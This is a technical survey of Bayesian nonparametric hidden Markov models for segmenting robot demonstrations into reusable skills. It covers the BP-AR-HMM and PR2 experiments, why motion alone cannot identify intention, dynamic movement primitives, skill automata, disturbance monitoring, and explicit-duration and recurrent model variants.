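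A prior on a finite number of components removes the stray clusters, but the inferred number still diverges when the component shapes are wrong. Researchers disagree about how hard these models are to compute. Miller and Harrison found that a well-designed sampler for them is nearly identical to one for a Dirichlet process mixture, while *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* calls them notoriously harder to compute, for instance when there are many components.

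For HMMs fitted by maximum likelihood, Pohle and colleagues also tested the integrated completed likelihood (ICL). It resembles BIC but scores the measurements together with the most probable state sequence, which penalises overlapping states. When measurements within a state depended on their predecessors, selection by ICL gave the correct two states in all 100 series. But this penalty can also merge real states that have similar measurements, such as an animal's resting and foraging.

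Richer emission models can reduce the misfit. Without noise, the second-order rule yₜ = 1.975yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ follows the smooth reach exactly, so one mode is enough. A reach that speeds up quickly and slows down gradually would need a different rule. Lehéricy (2016), in *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models*, proved that two non-Bayesian methods can estimate the number of states consistently without assuming a particular emission shape, but the proof still assumes that the data come from an HMM.

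Flexible emissions can also hide errors elsewhere in the model. *Flexible unimodal density estimation in hidden Markov models* (2025) simulated 100 datasets from two states, each with a single-peaked emission distribution, but with durations that an ordinary HMM cannot represent. An HMM with unrestricted emission shapes gave one state a false second peak in every dataset. Restricting each state to one peak prevented this and made the state labels more accurate.

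### The count as a tool for prediction

One defence of these models is that the number of modes should not be read as an estimate of the number of real steps. *The Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Semi-Markov Model* (2012) lists as a desirable property of the HDP prior that complexity can grow with the number of observations. The Dirichlet process assumes infinitely many components, so a fixed, finite number of true components already contradicts it. On this view, splitting the reach after ten demonstrations is a success, because the model now has enough data to describe a change in speed that it could previously treat only as noise.

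Redundant states need not matter for forecasting. Pohle and colleagues mention models of share prices that forecast well although nobody supposes that markets have a fixed number of states. Redundant states do matter for reusable motion primitives, as they do for identifying the speakers in a meeting, because a robot that builds one skill per mode uses both the number of modes and their labels.

Cai and colleagues suggest that a count from a finite dataset may still be useful if researchers account for its dependence on the amount of data. For robot demonstrations, this could mean fitting the same model to 5, 10, 20 and 40 demonstrations of one task by the same people. A count that levels off over this range is at least stable enough to use, while one that keeps rising should be reported only with the number of demonstrations used. The 33 modes from 124 motion-capture recordings do not provide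 this test, because the larger set also contains more kinds of activity.

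## Where movement patterns and intended steps come apart

A model can settle on a stable number of modes and still divide a task differently from the person who demonstrated it. Some of the clearest examples come from Niekum and colleagues' 2012 and 2015 studies, which used the BP-AR-HMM to segment demonstrations on the PR2, a two-armed wheeled research robot. There were no reference labels, so the only way to compare the modes with the intended steps is to look at what the arm was doing in each segment.

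### Three tasks on one robot

In the simulated pick-and-place task, the hand-written controllers paused between movements to plan the next one. Niekum and colleagues removed these pauses to avoid giving the algorithm an unfair advantage. The model still recognised the same movements across the five demonstrations, although the blocks were in different places. The researchers suggest that the reach to the green block became part of the placing segment because it flowed more smoothly into the next movement than the reach to the red block did, so the segment boundary seems to have depended on how the controllers joined the two movements.

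They count all five new layouts as successes, including the one where the block tumbled off, because the robot acted correctly on what its camera had seen. In a second test, they gave the model one demonstration already divided into skills and one undivided demonstration of the same task. The model matched every segment of the undivided demonstration to an existing skill. This is good evidence that it can recognise a repeated movement, though hand-written controllers produced both demonstrations and a person would have been less consistent.

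For the whiteboard task, a teacher guided a real PR2's arm through filling in a survey. The robot had to pick up a red marker and draw an X in the checkbox for "robot", not the ones for "male" or "female". The teacher gave two demonstrations for each of three arrangements of the board, the checkboxes and the marker container, plus the seventh, which ended with the marker above the robot's head. The model generally found three segments: reaching for the marker, grasping it and lifting it towards the checkbox, and drawing the X. It assigned the reaching and drawing segments to the same mode.

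Three of the demonstrations also began with a short extra mode that coincided with a twitch in the robot's shoulder, apparently from the teacher taking hold of the arm. In the seventh demonstration, the model assigned the reach and the grasp to the same modes as in the other six and gave only the overhead lift a new one. The twitch and the lift each got their own mode because they were unlike the other movements, but the teacher meant to show only the lift. The robot later completed the survey in three new arrangements.

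The peg-in-hole task tested whether the robot could learn to retry. It had to pick up a rectangular peg and insert it into a hole in a table. In three demonstrations, the peg went in at the first attempt. In the other eight, the teacher deliberately missed the hole several times, lifting the peg and trying again until it went in. Niekum and colleagues hoped each attempt would become a segment, so the robot could repeat that segment until the peg went in. Instead, the model put all the attempts in each demonstration into one long segment, which was longer when there were more retries.

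### Five kinds of mismatch

These differences between modes and steps have several causes.

| Cause | Example | Effect on the segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| One movement serves different purposes | Reaching for the marker and drawing the X | Two steps share a mode |
| One purpose involves different movements | Reaching for the red block and for the green block | One step is treated in two ways |
| A step repeats without a break | Retrying the peg | Several attempts form one segment |
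| The recording contains accidents | The teacher's first touch | A mode matches no step |
| The world changes but the motion does not | A screw catching in its hole | A step begins or ends without a cut |

Movements with different purposes can have almost the same VAR rule. Niekum and colleagues give the example of a small twist of the wrist during a grasp and the continuous twisting that screws a table leg into place. The order of movements could in principle separate the two twists, just as order separated the two Bs in the string ABCDEFEDCB. Suppose that one twist always comes before lifting, the other always comes before letting go, and both are equally common. Giving each twist its own mode then doubles the predicted probability of the next mode, a gain of 0.7 nats per twist. But a second rule for eight measurements adds a penalty of about 265 nats, so order alone would justify a second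 mode only after nearly 400 twists. This is an underestimate, because the penalty grows with the amount of data.

People differ in how they perform the same step. In *Doing It Your Way*, Koul, Cavallo and colleagues (2016) recorded 17 people grasping a bottle to pour from it, drink from it or put it in a box. They clustered 461 grasps by wrist and finger movement, separately for each purpose. Pouring and drinking each gave three clusters, and placing gave two. In all but four trials, one person's grasps for a given purpose fell into the same cluster. The clusters therefore represented personal styles, although the algorithm had no information about who made each grasp.

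This study shows that one purpose can produce several well-defined groups of movements. The researchers did not test an HMM, and because they clustered each purpose separately, the results do not show whether style would outweigh purpose in a mixed set.

In an HMM, staying in a mode and starting it again are the same transition, so consecutive attempts with the same label always form one segment, whatever the value of κ. Niekum and colleagues point out that the retries would have been visible as a repeating pair if lifting the peg and inserting it had been separate modes. However, four attempts would then need six switches between inserting and lifting, a penalty of about 23 nats per demonstration at the 3.8 nats per switch in the earlier examples. Separate modes would have to improve the fit by more than this plus the penalty for an extra mode.

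**Accidents of recording.** The model correctly detected the shoulder twitch, since the arm did move unusually. But a robot that replays a demonstration segment by segment could reproduce the twitch as if it were part of the task. The pauses in the simulated demonstrations could have made the cuts look better than the movements alone justified. A human teacher may also pause between steps, or halfway through one to get a better grip on the arm.

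Some steps are defined by a change in the world, such as the peg ending up in the hole. A failed attempt to insert the peg can look much like a successful one until the end, and the model received no measurement of whether the peg was in the hole. Niekum and colleagues suggest that a force sensor could let the robot detect whether a screw is in place instead of guessing from noisy positions. In his thesis, *Semantically Grounded Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations* (2013), Niekum adds that a concept like "screw is in hole" may need a level of understanding beyond the techniques of the time. His example is recognising that a fork and a toothpick can both pick up cheese because both have points.

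Some boundaries have no direct physical signal. *Episodes, events, and models* describes someone who walks into a colleague's office, sits down, talks and later leaves for a bar. A meeting begins and ends, but no single observable cue marks either moment. According to *Development of Event Segmentation in Language and Cognition*, people perceive boundaries when objects, intentions, goals or causes change, as well as when movement does. *Inferring action structure and causal relationships in continuous sequences of human action* (Buchsbaum, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) analyses how an ideal Bayesian observer should combine statistical patterns in a sequence of actions with evidence about which actions cause effects, whereas the BP-AR-HMM uses only the statistical patterns.

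### Why motion alone cannot identify intention

Some of these mismatches might disappear with better emissions or more measurements. But if two intentions produce exactly the same distribution of recordings, no model can tell them apart. Let a and b be the two intentions and y a recording. By Bayes' rule,

p(a | y)/p(b | y) = [p(a)/p(b)] × [p(y | a)/p(y | b)].

The last fraction is 1 for every recording, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how many demonstrations there are. A prior can favour *a* over *b*, but it will favour *a* just as strongly when the demonstrator meant *b*.

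The argument also applies to segmentations produced by the BP-AR-HMM and the sticky HDP-HMM, although neither model has a variable for intention. If two tasks produce the same distribution of recordings, they also produce the same distribution of segmentations, whatever prior the model uses.

Suppose two people each wipe a table twice with identical strokes. One is cleaning and treats the whole recording as one step. The other spreads polish on the first pass and buffs it on the second, which makes two steps of equal length. Their reference labellings disagree at half the time steps, so any segmentation given to both must have an average Hamming error of at least 25%. This limit applies to any method that uses only the motion, including a neural network.

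Statisticians call a feature of a model identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it. If the hidden structure isn't identifiable, two models can fit every possible dataset equally well and still have different hidden structures. In *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026), Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues prove that a broad class of switching models is identifiable. Under their assumptions, the data distribution determines each mode's rule and the switching probabilities, apart from the arbitrary numbering of the modes. If those probabilities also meet a smoothness condition, the data distribution determines the number of modes too.

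One step of the proof compares recordings that end at the same point but have different histories. Each history makes a different mode the most probable, so the prediction for the next measurement mixes the modes' rules in different proportions. With enough different mixtures, one can solve for the individual rules, much as enough equations determine several unknowns. This requires that modes tend to persist and that their rules differ enough for some histories to clearly indicate each mode.

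The theorem also assumes that no two modes have the same rule. This assumption fails when a twist for grasping and a twist for screwing follow the same dynamics. So even with unlimited data and a correct model, the theorem guarantees the recovery of distinct movement patterns, but not of their purposes.

### When purposes leave traces

The usual reply is that people rarely move in exactly the same way for different purposes. *The visible face of intention* describes an early experiment in which people grasped a disk and then either fitted it carefully into place or threw it. They spent longer slowing down before the grasp when they were going to fit it. If purpose changes the movement like this, the two distributions differ and the impossibility argument does not apply. Whether the difference is large enough to detect is then an empirical question.

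Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016), in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, measured such traces in 17 people grasping a bottle either to pour from it or to drink from it. They analysed only the reach and grasp, before the pouring or drinking began. A statistical classifier identified the purpose of 92.3% of the movements from 16 features, including wrist height and hand angle. The traces were apparently strong, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples and only had to choose between two known purposes. It may also have benefited from training on other grasps by the same person, since the test held out one case at a time.

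Human observers had much more trouble with the same movements. Cavallo and colleagues measured observers' discrimination by the area under the curve, where chance is 0.5. Observers scored 0.61 on 100 representative grasps, but their score of 0.53 on a fuller set of 256 was not reliably above chance. They did better, getting 68% correct, on grasps selected because a model of earlier observers' choices predicted that people would judge them accurately. *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* reports accuracies of 73% for pouring and 74% for drinking.

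*Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) used videos closer to what someone would see across a dinner table. The actors grasped a cup either to drink from it or to move it, and wore hats that hid their eyes. A preregistered experiment with 50 people found strong evidence that observers could not tell from the grasp which of the two the actor intended. This suggests that people rely heavily on other information, such as the objects and the situation, to understand each other's everyday actions, although a motion-capture system might still detect a difference between the grasps.

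Segmentation can use movement to distinguish steps with different purposes only under certain conditions. The purposes must place different demands on the movement, as fitting an object into place and throwing it do. The sensors must record the part of the body that moves differently. A robot gripper has no fingers to arrange differently for pouring and drinking, and guiding a robot's arm may remove other habits that people show when they use their own hands. The difference must also stand out from the variation between people. Koul and colleagues found that each person's way of moving is highly consistent.

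Even if a grasp's purpose reliably affects the movement, the model may not assign it a separate mode. Suppose that each grasp provides one nat of evidence about its purpose on average. If the robot already had a model of how people grasp for each purpose, ten grasps for the same purpose would give odds of about 22,000 to one. An unsupervised BP-AR-HMM must first learn a separate rule for each purpose, so it would need hundreds of examples, as with the twists, before separate modes became more probable than a shared one. A classifier's success with labelled movements is therefore only weak evidence that these models will find the same distinction without labels.

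### Motion categories instead of subgoals

Niekum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own results. They call the BP-AR-HMM's labels "motion categories" and distinguish them from task-relevant actions. Niekum describes the categories more bluntly in the thesis as "not semantically meaningful actions".

Their remedy assumes that examples of the same step generally fall into one motion category, though a category may contain several steps. Later processing can then split a category, for instance by the object at which each movement ends, which is how they separated reaching for the marker from drawing the X. The assumption is reasonable for one teacher who performs a step consistently. It is less so for several teachers with different styles, because their examples of one step may fall into different categories, which splitting cannot join. Splitting categories also cannot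 recover a boundary inside a segment, so it could not separate the attempts to insert the peg.

After the peg-in-hole experiment, Niekum and colleagues say that their system could find loops in principle but may often fail to in practice because of the level of detail at which it segments. They suggest that the deeper problem may be that it infers statistical categories of motion instead of the subgoals that the demonstrations imply. For the peg, every attempt has the same subgoal, and the reason to try again is that the peg is still outside the hole. Nakahashi et al. (2016) show in *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* that Bayesian nonparametric models can infer subgoals too.

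## Turning segments into skills a robot can run

The BP-AR-HMM produces segments with mode labels, which a robot cannot execute. The VAR rules would make poor controllers because they cannot encode a target. Niekum and colleagues therefore use the rules only to group segments, and build the skills from the recorded movements. They identify the object each movement relates to, fit a controller that can reach that object in a new place, and build a graph of which movements can follow which.

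### Finding the object a movement relates to

Niekum and colleagues give each known object a coordinate frame with the object at its origin, and add one frame centred on the robot's torso. They plot the endpoint of every segment in each frame and look for clusters of endpoints within a set distance of one another. If a reach always ends at the same place relative to a cup, even when the cup has moved, the cup is probably its target.

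In this invented example, three reaches come from one mode, and each number is the hand's position at the end of a reach, in centimetres along one axis.

| Demonstration | Relative to the torso | Relative to the cup | Relative to the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | −2 | −30 |
| 2 | 55 | −1 | −5 |
| 3 | 31 | −2 | −34 |

With a threshold of 3 cm, the endpoints form a cluster only in the cup's frame, so the algorithm assigns all three reaches to the cup. It ignores clusters with a single member. If an endpoint belongs to clusters in several frames, the algorithm uses the frame with the largest cluster.

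The method depends on the teacher moving the objects between demonstrations. If the cup had stayed in one place, the endpoints would have clustered equally well relative to the torso and relative to the cup, and the robot could have learned to reach for an empty spot on the table. Two objects that always move together cause the same ambiguity. A person also chooses the candidate objects in advance and, on the real robot, attaches visual markers to them.

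### Dynamic movement primitives

The controller for each segment is a dynamic movement primitive (DMP), a set of equations that pulls the hand towards a goal along a path like the demonstrated one. For one coordinate x of the hand, with a dot for the rate of change, the equations are

τ v̇ = K(g − x) − Dv − K(g − x₀)s + K f(s)
τ ẋ = v
τ ṡ = −αs.

Here g is the goal, x₀ is the starting position, v is the scaled velocity, and τ sets the overall speed. K and α are unrelated to the number of modes and the concentration parameter. The phase s replaces clock time, starting at 1 and decaying towards 0 as the movement proceeds.

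The first term acts like a spring, pulling the hand towards the goal with a force that grows with distance. The second acts like a damper, resisting motion. With D = 2√K, the hand approaches the goal as fast as it can without overshooting. The third term cancels the spring at the start, when x = x₀ and s = 1, so that the arm does not jerk into motion.

A spring and damper alone would produce much the same simple approach every time. The forcing term f(s) supplies the shape of the demonstrated movement, such as lifting over the rim of a box:

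f(s) = s × (w₁ψ₁(s) + w₂ψ₂(s) + … + w_Nψ_N(s)).

The functions ψᵢ are fixed curves, and the weights wᵢ determine how much of each to include. Because f contains the factor s, it fades out by the end of the movement, leaving the spring and damper to bring the hand to the goal.

To learn the weights, set g to the last position in the segment and solve the first equation for f:

f(s) = (τ²ẍ + τDẋ)/K − (g − x) + (g − x₀)s.

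The recording supplies everything on the right, so ordinary linear regression finds the weights. (The 2015 paper prints a formula that divides by g − x₀ and belongs to an older version of the equations. The one here follows from the equations above.)

For a new scene, the robot moves g so that it has the same offset from the object as in the demonstration. The equations are linear in the goal and the forcing term does not depend on it. If the goal moves by Δ and the starting position stays the same, the new path is therefore

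x_new(t) = x_old(t) + h(t)Δ,

where h rises smoothly from 0 to 1, whatever the shape of the movement. Moving the goal by 20 cm barely changes the start of the path and shifts the end by the full 20 cm. If the start and the goal both move by Δ, the whole path moves by Δ. An X drawn on a whiteboard therefore keeps its shape only if the robot starts drawing from the right place relative to the checkbox.

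Niekum and colleagues fit each DMP to one recorded example, even when the mode contains many. They acknowledge that this wastes data, but averaging examples is risky. One person may reach around an obstacle on the left and another on the right, and the average of the two paths would run into it.

### From a fixed sequence to an automaton

The earliest version of the system chose the demonstration whose starting layout was most similar to the current one and ran its DMPs in order. If the robot missed a grasp, it carried on with an empty gripper. In *Incremental Semantically Grounded Learning from Demonstration*, Niekum, Chitta and colleagues replaced the fixed sequence with a finite-state automaton. This is a graph in which each node holds the examples of one skill and arrows lead to the skills that may come next.

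At first, each mode has one node. An arrow runs from node a to node b if a segment of mode a came directly before a segment of mode b in any demonstration. Suppose one demonstration goes reach, grasp, lift, and another goes reach, grasp, pull closer, grasp, lift. The grasp node then has arrows to both pulling and lifting. After a grasp, the robot compares the current positions of its arms and the objects with those at the end of each recorded grasp, and does whatever followed the most similar one. At the chosen node, it picks the example that began in the most similar situation and fits a DMP to it.

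The arrows limit the robot's options, which makes each choice easier. They also give it a simple memory, since two situations that look the same to its sensors may belong to different nodes.

### Splitting nodes

One node per mode is not enough when a mode contains movements with different purposes, such as the wrist twist in a grasp and the twist that screws in a table leg. Node splitting separates them by what came before. For each node with several parents (nodes that lead into it), the algorithm tries every division of the parents into two groups, which also divides the node's examples in two. It splits the node if any of the following holds:

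- The two groups of examples have no coordinate frame in common.
- They have no successor in common.
- Their lengths come from significantly different distributions.

The second test splits the node if one kind of twist follows reaching and leads to lifting, while the other follows holding the tabletop and leads to letting go. In the earlier example, order alone justified a second BP-AR-HMM mode only after nearly 400 twists. Node splitting can work with two because it adds no movement rule. But when each group has only one example, any accidental difference in what came next causes a split. A single mislabelled segment can also block a correct split by giving two large groups a successor in common.

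The third test is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each length, calculate the share of examples in each group that are no longer than that. If G is the largest difference between the two shares, and the groups have m and n examples, the test statistic is

z = G √(mn/(m + n)).

The standard test finds a significant difference when z is above a critical value, about 1.36 at the 5% level. Both papers print the opposite rule, which splits when z is below the critical value. This is probably a misprint, since the text describes splitting when lengths differ significantly. The published automaton also contains paths that still merge after splitting, which the printed rule would have been unlikely to allow with so few examples.

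In its standard form, the test has little power on small sets of demonstrations. With three examples in each group, z cannot exceed 1.22, so the test never causes a split. With four in each group, it causes one only if every example in one group is longer than every example in the other.

### Assembling a table

Niekum and colleagues tested the automaton on part of the assembly of a small IKEA table. The PR2 had to pick up a leg, insert its screw into a hole in the tabletop, change arms, hold the tabletop still and screw the leg in. A teacher guided the arms through the task eight times, sliding the screw around near the hole until it dropped in, so that small errors in the robot's vision would matter less. Some of the segment boundaries came directly from the teacher, who pressed a button to change arms and forced a cut each time.

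Splitting turned a tangled graph into a nearly linear one, but the robot still sometimes missed the leg when it lay at an awkward angle, or could not reach the right part of it when it was too far away. The teacher gave one interactive correction for each problem, stopping the robot with a button and guiding it through the rest of the task. After a correction, the robot treats the whole recording as another demonstration, segments all the data again and rebuilds the automaton. The new automaton had branches near the beginning for grasping again and for pulling the leg closer, and these rejoined the main sequence once the robot had grasped the leg.

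The researchers then compared four ways of choosing the next skill, with ten trials each. All the layouts were new, but the researchers designed the "too far" and "difficult angle" ones to resemble the situations in the corrections. A trial succeeded if the leg stood on its own when the robot let go. During a trial, the operator could help by moving an object or the robot's hand by up to 5 cm.

| Method | Leg straight and close (4 trials) | Leg too far away (3) | Difficult angle (3) | Total successes | Average assists per success |
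|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every skill always available | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Automaton without splitting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Automaton with splitting | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 1.86 |
| Splitting and corrections | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 1.33 |

When every skill was available, the robot mostly failed by choosing the wrong one or repeating the same one forever. With the unsplit automaton, it avoided endless loops but still chose unsuitable skills and examples, because some nodes mixed movements that served different parts of the task.

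The difference between zero successes and seven is the most informative result. The automata with and without splitting used the same cuts, modes and coordinate frames from the original eight demonstrations, and differed only in how they grouped the segments. The raw modes therefore became usable as steps only once the algorithm added information about order, objects and length. The cuts were at least good enough for this task, but Niekum and colleagues did not try the same procedure with cuts from another method, so the experiment does not show that the BP-AR-HMM's cuts are better than, say, those of a changepoint detector.

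The evidence for corrections is weaker. With ten trials per method, the difference between seven and nine successes could easily be due to chance, although both extra successes came where the robot had previously stretched out its arm and stopped short of the leg. Assists fell from eight to four over the three difficult angles but rose from five to six over the four easy layouts. Most of the remaining assists made up for small errors in locating the screw and the hole. Further corrections did not help with these errors, which appeared random, because a correction can only teach the robot to respond to a problem that it can observe and that follows a pattern.

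Only one of the 40 trials succeeded without human help. Because of this assistance, the results test how well the robot chose and ordered its movements more than whether it could assemble the table alone.

### Success as evidence of intended steps

A successful run is evidence that the segments match the intended steps only if a different segmentation would have failed. Suppose the model had placed no cut between grasping the leg and inserting it. A single DMP would cover both, with its goal at the hole in the tabletop. If the tabletop moved by 20 cm but the leg did not, the path would already have shifted towards the new goal by the time the gripper closed, and the robot could miss the leg. Success after the objects have been moved independently is therefore good evidence for a cut between steps that involve different objects.

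It reveals much less about divisions within one of those parts. Reaching for a block and placing something on it are both movements relative to the same block, so one DMP can cover both and still work after the block moves. This is why the robot could succeed at pick-and-place even though the model had merged the reach for the green block with the placing movement. A needless cut halfway through a reach could also be harmless, provided the two halves join up and the robot runs them in order. If all the objects and the robot's starting position shift by the same amount, almost any segmentation will work.

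A robot's failure is also ambiguous, because the segmentation may or may not be the cause. When the leg was too far away, the robot had the right sequence of steps but no way to carry out the first one. In the peg-in-hole task, the segmentation was wrong.

### Monitoring a skill as it runs

Later robots use sticky HDP-HMMs with VAR emissions to detect when a movement is going wrong. *Robot Introspection with Bayesian Nonparametric Vector Autoregressive Hidden Markov Models* runs such a model alongside the robot's control program to monitor the task. In *Recovering from External Disturbances in Online Manipulation through State-Dependent Revertive Recovery Policies*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2017) train one model per skill on normal runs. When the sensor readings become too improbable, the robot returns to an earlier skill that a person has marked as a safe place to resume. In pick-and-place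 and drawer-opening tasks where people knocked the arm once or repeatedly, the robot recovered 88% of the time on average.

*Endowing Robots with Longer-term Autonomy by Recovering from External Disturbances in Manipulation* (2018) applies the same idea to a Baxter robot that packs household objects into a box. The system detects disturbances from the change in log likelihood at each time step, which is the log probability of the newest measurement given all the earlier ones. In one example, this value stayed between 10 and 45 during normal movement and fell to between −100 and −1,000 when someone hit the arm. The system trained each skill's model on only seven normal runs and detected disturbances with 93% accuracy over 766 trials.

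A second set of models then identifies the type of disturbance, such as a collision with a person or a dropped object, with 96% accuracy. Five robotics students looked at examples of each disturbance and chose which skill the robot should run next. For an object that slipped on the way to the box, all 25 choices were to go back and pick it up again. If repeating skills fails twice in a row, the robot stops and asks for a new demonstration. For accidental disturbances, recovery succeeded in 99% of attempts when the robot was given the correct type and in 93% when it relied on its own classification.

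These systems don't have to find steps, because a person taught the skills one at a time. The hidden modes describe patterns within a skill, and they don't need to match intended steps as long as they predict the sensor readings well. However, a harmless bump can raise an alarm, and a missed grasp is detectable only if it changes the sensor readings. Missed grasps were the hardest type to classify. The system mistook 11% of them for slipped objects, and the researchers attribute this mainly to a noisy touch sensor.

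Willibald and Lee monitor skills that their algorithm finds automatically from subgoals and sensor readings, without an HMM. They tested the monitor on a robot that grasps and locks a storage box, with four kinds of disturbance. The monitor detected every disturbance and raised no false alarms when each skill had its own model. A single model for the whole task missed two of the four kinds entirely and raised a false alarm in every successful run. When the robot meets a new kind of disturbance, a person demonstrates how to recover. The algorithm segments this demonstration too and attaches the new skills to the interrupted skill.

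## Models with explicit durations, two levels or curved motion

Some mismatches between modes and steps come from simplifications in the HMM. Several later models each remove one of these simplifications but keep a hierarchical Dirichlet process prior. Most of their tests used data other than robot demonstrations, so it is less certain how much they would help a robot.

### A duration for every segment

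Even in a sticky model, the most probable duration of a mode is a single step. If a mode has a 0.95 chance of continuing at each time step, the probability that it lasts exactly d steps is 0.05 × 0.95^(d−1). This geometric distribution has a mean of 20 steps, but it makes a duration of one step 2.7 times as probable as one of 20. A Poisson distribution with the same mean is much closer to how long reaches really take:

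| Duration | Geometric | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 steps | 23% | 0.007% |
| 15 to 25 steps | 21% | 78% |
| More than 40 steps | 13% | 0.003% |

In *Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models*, Matthew Johnson and Alan Willsky describe the HDP hidden semi-Markov model (HDP-HSMM), which draws a duration for each segment. If the previous segment had mode j, the next one has

mode k ~ π̄ⱼ
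duration D ~ g(ωₖ),

and the next D measurements all come from mode k. The row π̄ⱼ is the usual HDP-HMM row with the self-transition removed and the other probabilities rescaled. Each mode has its own duration parameter ωₖ, so grasps can be short and carries long.

If the duration distribution g is Poisson with a mean of 30 steps, the log probability of a six-second carry is 12 nats lower than that of a three-second one, compared with 1 nat lower under a geometric distribution with the same mean. The Poisson model might therefore split a long carry between two modes only because its duration is improbable. A negative binomial distribution is more flexible and includes the geometric as a special case. When Johnson and Willsky fitted the negative binomial version to data from an ordinary HMM, it correctly recovered geometric durations.

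Durations can also separate movements that follow the same rule. *The Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Semi-Markov Model* demonstrates this kind of model on Morse code, where dots and dashes are the same tone held for different lengths. The two wrist twists in the table assembly could also differ in duration. If the twist in a grasp takes about five steps and the one that drives the screw takes about 40, modeling their durations with separate Poisson distributions instead of a shared one raises the log-likelihood by roughly 7 nats per twist. About 40 twists would then be enough to justify a second mode, compared with nearly 400 when using order alone.

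Without self-transitions, two attempts at inserting a peg still cannot be consecutive segments of the same mode. Johnson and Willsky point out that the model can allow self-transitions, which even simplifies inference, but g then no longer describes a mode's total duration. That would be an advantage for repeated attempts. With VAR emissions, however, nothing in the movement rule marks the start of a new attempt, so the cuts between attempts would depend almost entirely on the expected duration.

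Explicit durations make the backward pass slower, because it must sum over every possible length of the next segment as well as its mode:

B*ₜ(k) = Σ_d p(D = d | k) × p(next d measurements | k) × Bₜ₊_d(k)
Bₜ(j) = Σₖ π̄ⱼₖ B*ₜ(k).

Here Bₜ(j) is the probability of the observations after time t if a segment of mode j ends there, and B*ₜ(k) is the same probability if a segment of mode k starts at the next step. A further term covers a segment still in progress when the recording ends. For the earlier example with 400 time steps and ten modes, computing these probabilities takes about 41 times as many operations as for an HMM. Limiting segments to 50 steps reduces the factor to six.

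A changepoint detector can reduce the computation further by proposing a short list of possible cuts. With 40 candidates, the pass would take about half as many operations as the ordinary HMM. But the model could not make a cut that the detector had missed, a weakness it would partly share with two-stage methods.

Johnson and Willsky simulated data from four states with Poisson durations. The HDP-HSMM inferred four states, while the HDP-HMM often inferred the wrong number. BIC also often selected the wrong number in the simulations by Pohle and colleagues.

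Their test on real data was to estimate how much electricity each of five household devices used from the total for the house. Over 18 day-long recordings from four houses, average accuracy was 81.5% with explicit durations and 67.2% with a sticky HDP-HMM. Both models had the same priors on the measurements and the same expected durations, so the comparison is good evidence that the shape of the duration distribution matters. But a refrigerator's cycle is much more regular than a person's movements, so the gain for demonstrations could be smaller.

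*Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* also allows constraints on the order of states. A left-to-right version never returns to an earlier state, which suits tasks in which each step occurs once in a fixed order. It could not label a second reach as a repeat of the first.

### Letting the measurements decide when a movement ends

A reach for a distant cup takes longer than a reach for a near one, but both end at a cup. Where the hand is can therefore say more about when a reach will end than how long it has lasted. *The Recurrent Sticky Hierarchical Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Model* makes the probability of staying in mode j depend on the latest measurement:

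sⱼ,ₜ₊₁ = 1/(1 + exp(−(Rⱼᵀyₜ + rⱼ))).

Each mode j has its own weights Rⱼ and constant rⱼ. With probability 1 − s, the next mode comes from a separate transition row, as in the disentangled model. Suppose the only measurement is the hand's height above the table in centimetres, and the reach mode has R = 0.5 and r = −1. The probability of continuing the reach is then 99.99% at 20 cm, 88% at 6 cm and 50% at 2 cm.

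Adding Pólya-Gamma random variables lets the sampler update R and r almost as easily as in linear regression. The number of operations per iteration grows as it does for an ordinary HMM, so this model needs less computation than one with explicit durations.

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs. All four models used VAR emissions.

| Model | Simulated race track, 4 states | Honey bee dances, 3 movements |
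|---|---|---|
| HDP-HMM | 82% | 77% |
| Sticky HDP-HMM | 88% | 87% |
| Disentangled sticky HDP-HMM | 95% | 84% |
| Recurrent sticky HDP-HMM | 97% | 87% |

On the track, the other models often failed to distinguish the two straights, which the simulation treats as different states. A driver might well describe both as "driving straight", so the extra accuracy does not clearly mean that a model is better at finding intended steps. On the bee dances, the recurrent model reached the highest likelihood but only matched the sticky model's accuracy.

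On video of mouse behaviour, the recurrent and disentangled models used almost the same number of states, 33 and 34 on average, but the recurrent model switched between them 20% less often. It was less sensitive to small changes in direction because it also used position. There were no human labels to show whether it missed real switches.

For a robot, the main difficulty is that R and r refer to fixed coordinates. If the cup moves from the table to a shelf, the height where earlier reaches ended is no longer informative. Measuring the hand's distance from the cup would solve this, but someone would first have to know that the cup matters.

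Mignemi and colleagues instead let transition probabilities depend on time. For each state, their model groups the time points that share a row of transition probabilities, so a change halfway through a recording can produce a second row instead of an extra state. In the simulation where the infinite HMM found a false third state, their model found the correct two and labelled 99.9% of the time steps correctly. However, all the recordings must follow the same timeline, so demonstrations by people who perform a task at different speeds would need aligning first.

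### Grouping movements into words

A spoken word is a sequence of sounds that also occur in other words. Linguists call this two-level structure double articulation. Movement may have a similar structure, with reaching, grasping and lifting forming a longer unit, "pick up".

The two-stage method of Taniguchi, Hamahata and Iwahashi depends heavily on the labels from its first stage, the sticky HDP-HMM. So does a later version that groups the labels with a nonparametric language model. If one of ten pickups contains a single wrong label, the second stage receives a different string of labels and may treat it as a different word.

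*Nonparametric Bayesian Double Articulation Analyzer for Direct Language Acquisition from Continuous Speech Signals* (Taniguchi, Nagasaka and Nakashima, 2015) combines the two levels, letters and words, in one model. Each word has a fixed spelling, generated from a transition matrix over letters. A second transition matrix gives the probability that one word follows another. Both matrices have HDP priors, and each letter has its own emission and duration distributions, as in the HDP-HSMM.

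The sampler chooses words before it sets where each letter begins and ends, summing over all the possible divisions. A three-letter word covering ten time steps, for example, can be divided among its letters in 36 ways. To choose a word's spelling, the sampler draws a candidate from each of several individual occurrences, weights each candidate by how well it explains the word's other occurrences, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, so a clear occurrence can help determine the spelling of an unclear one.

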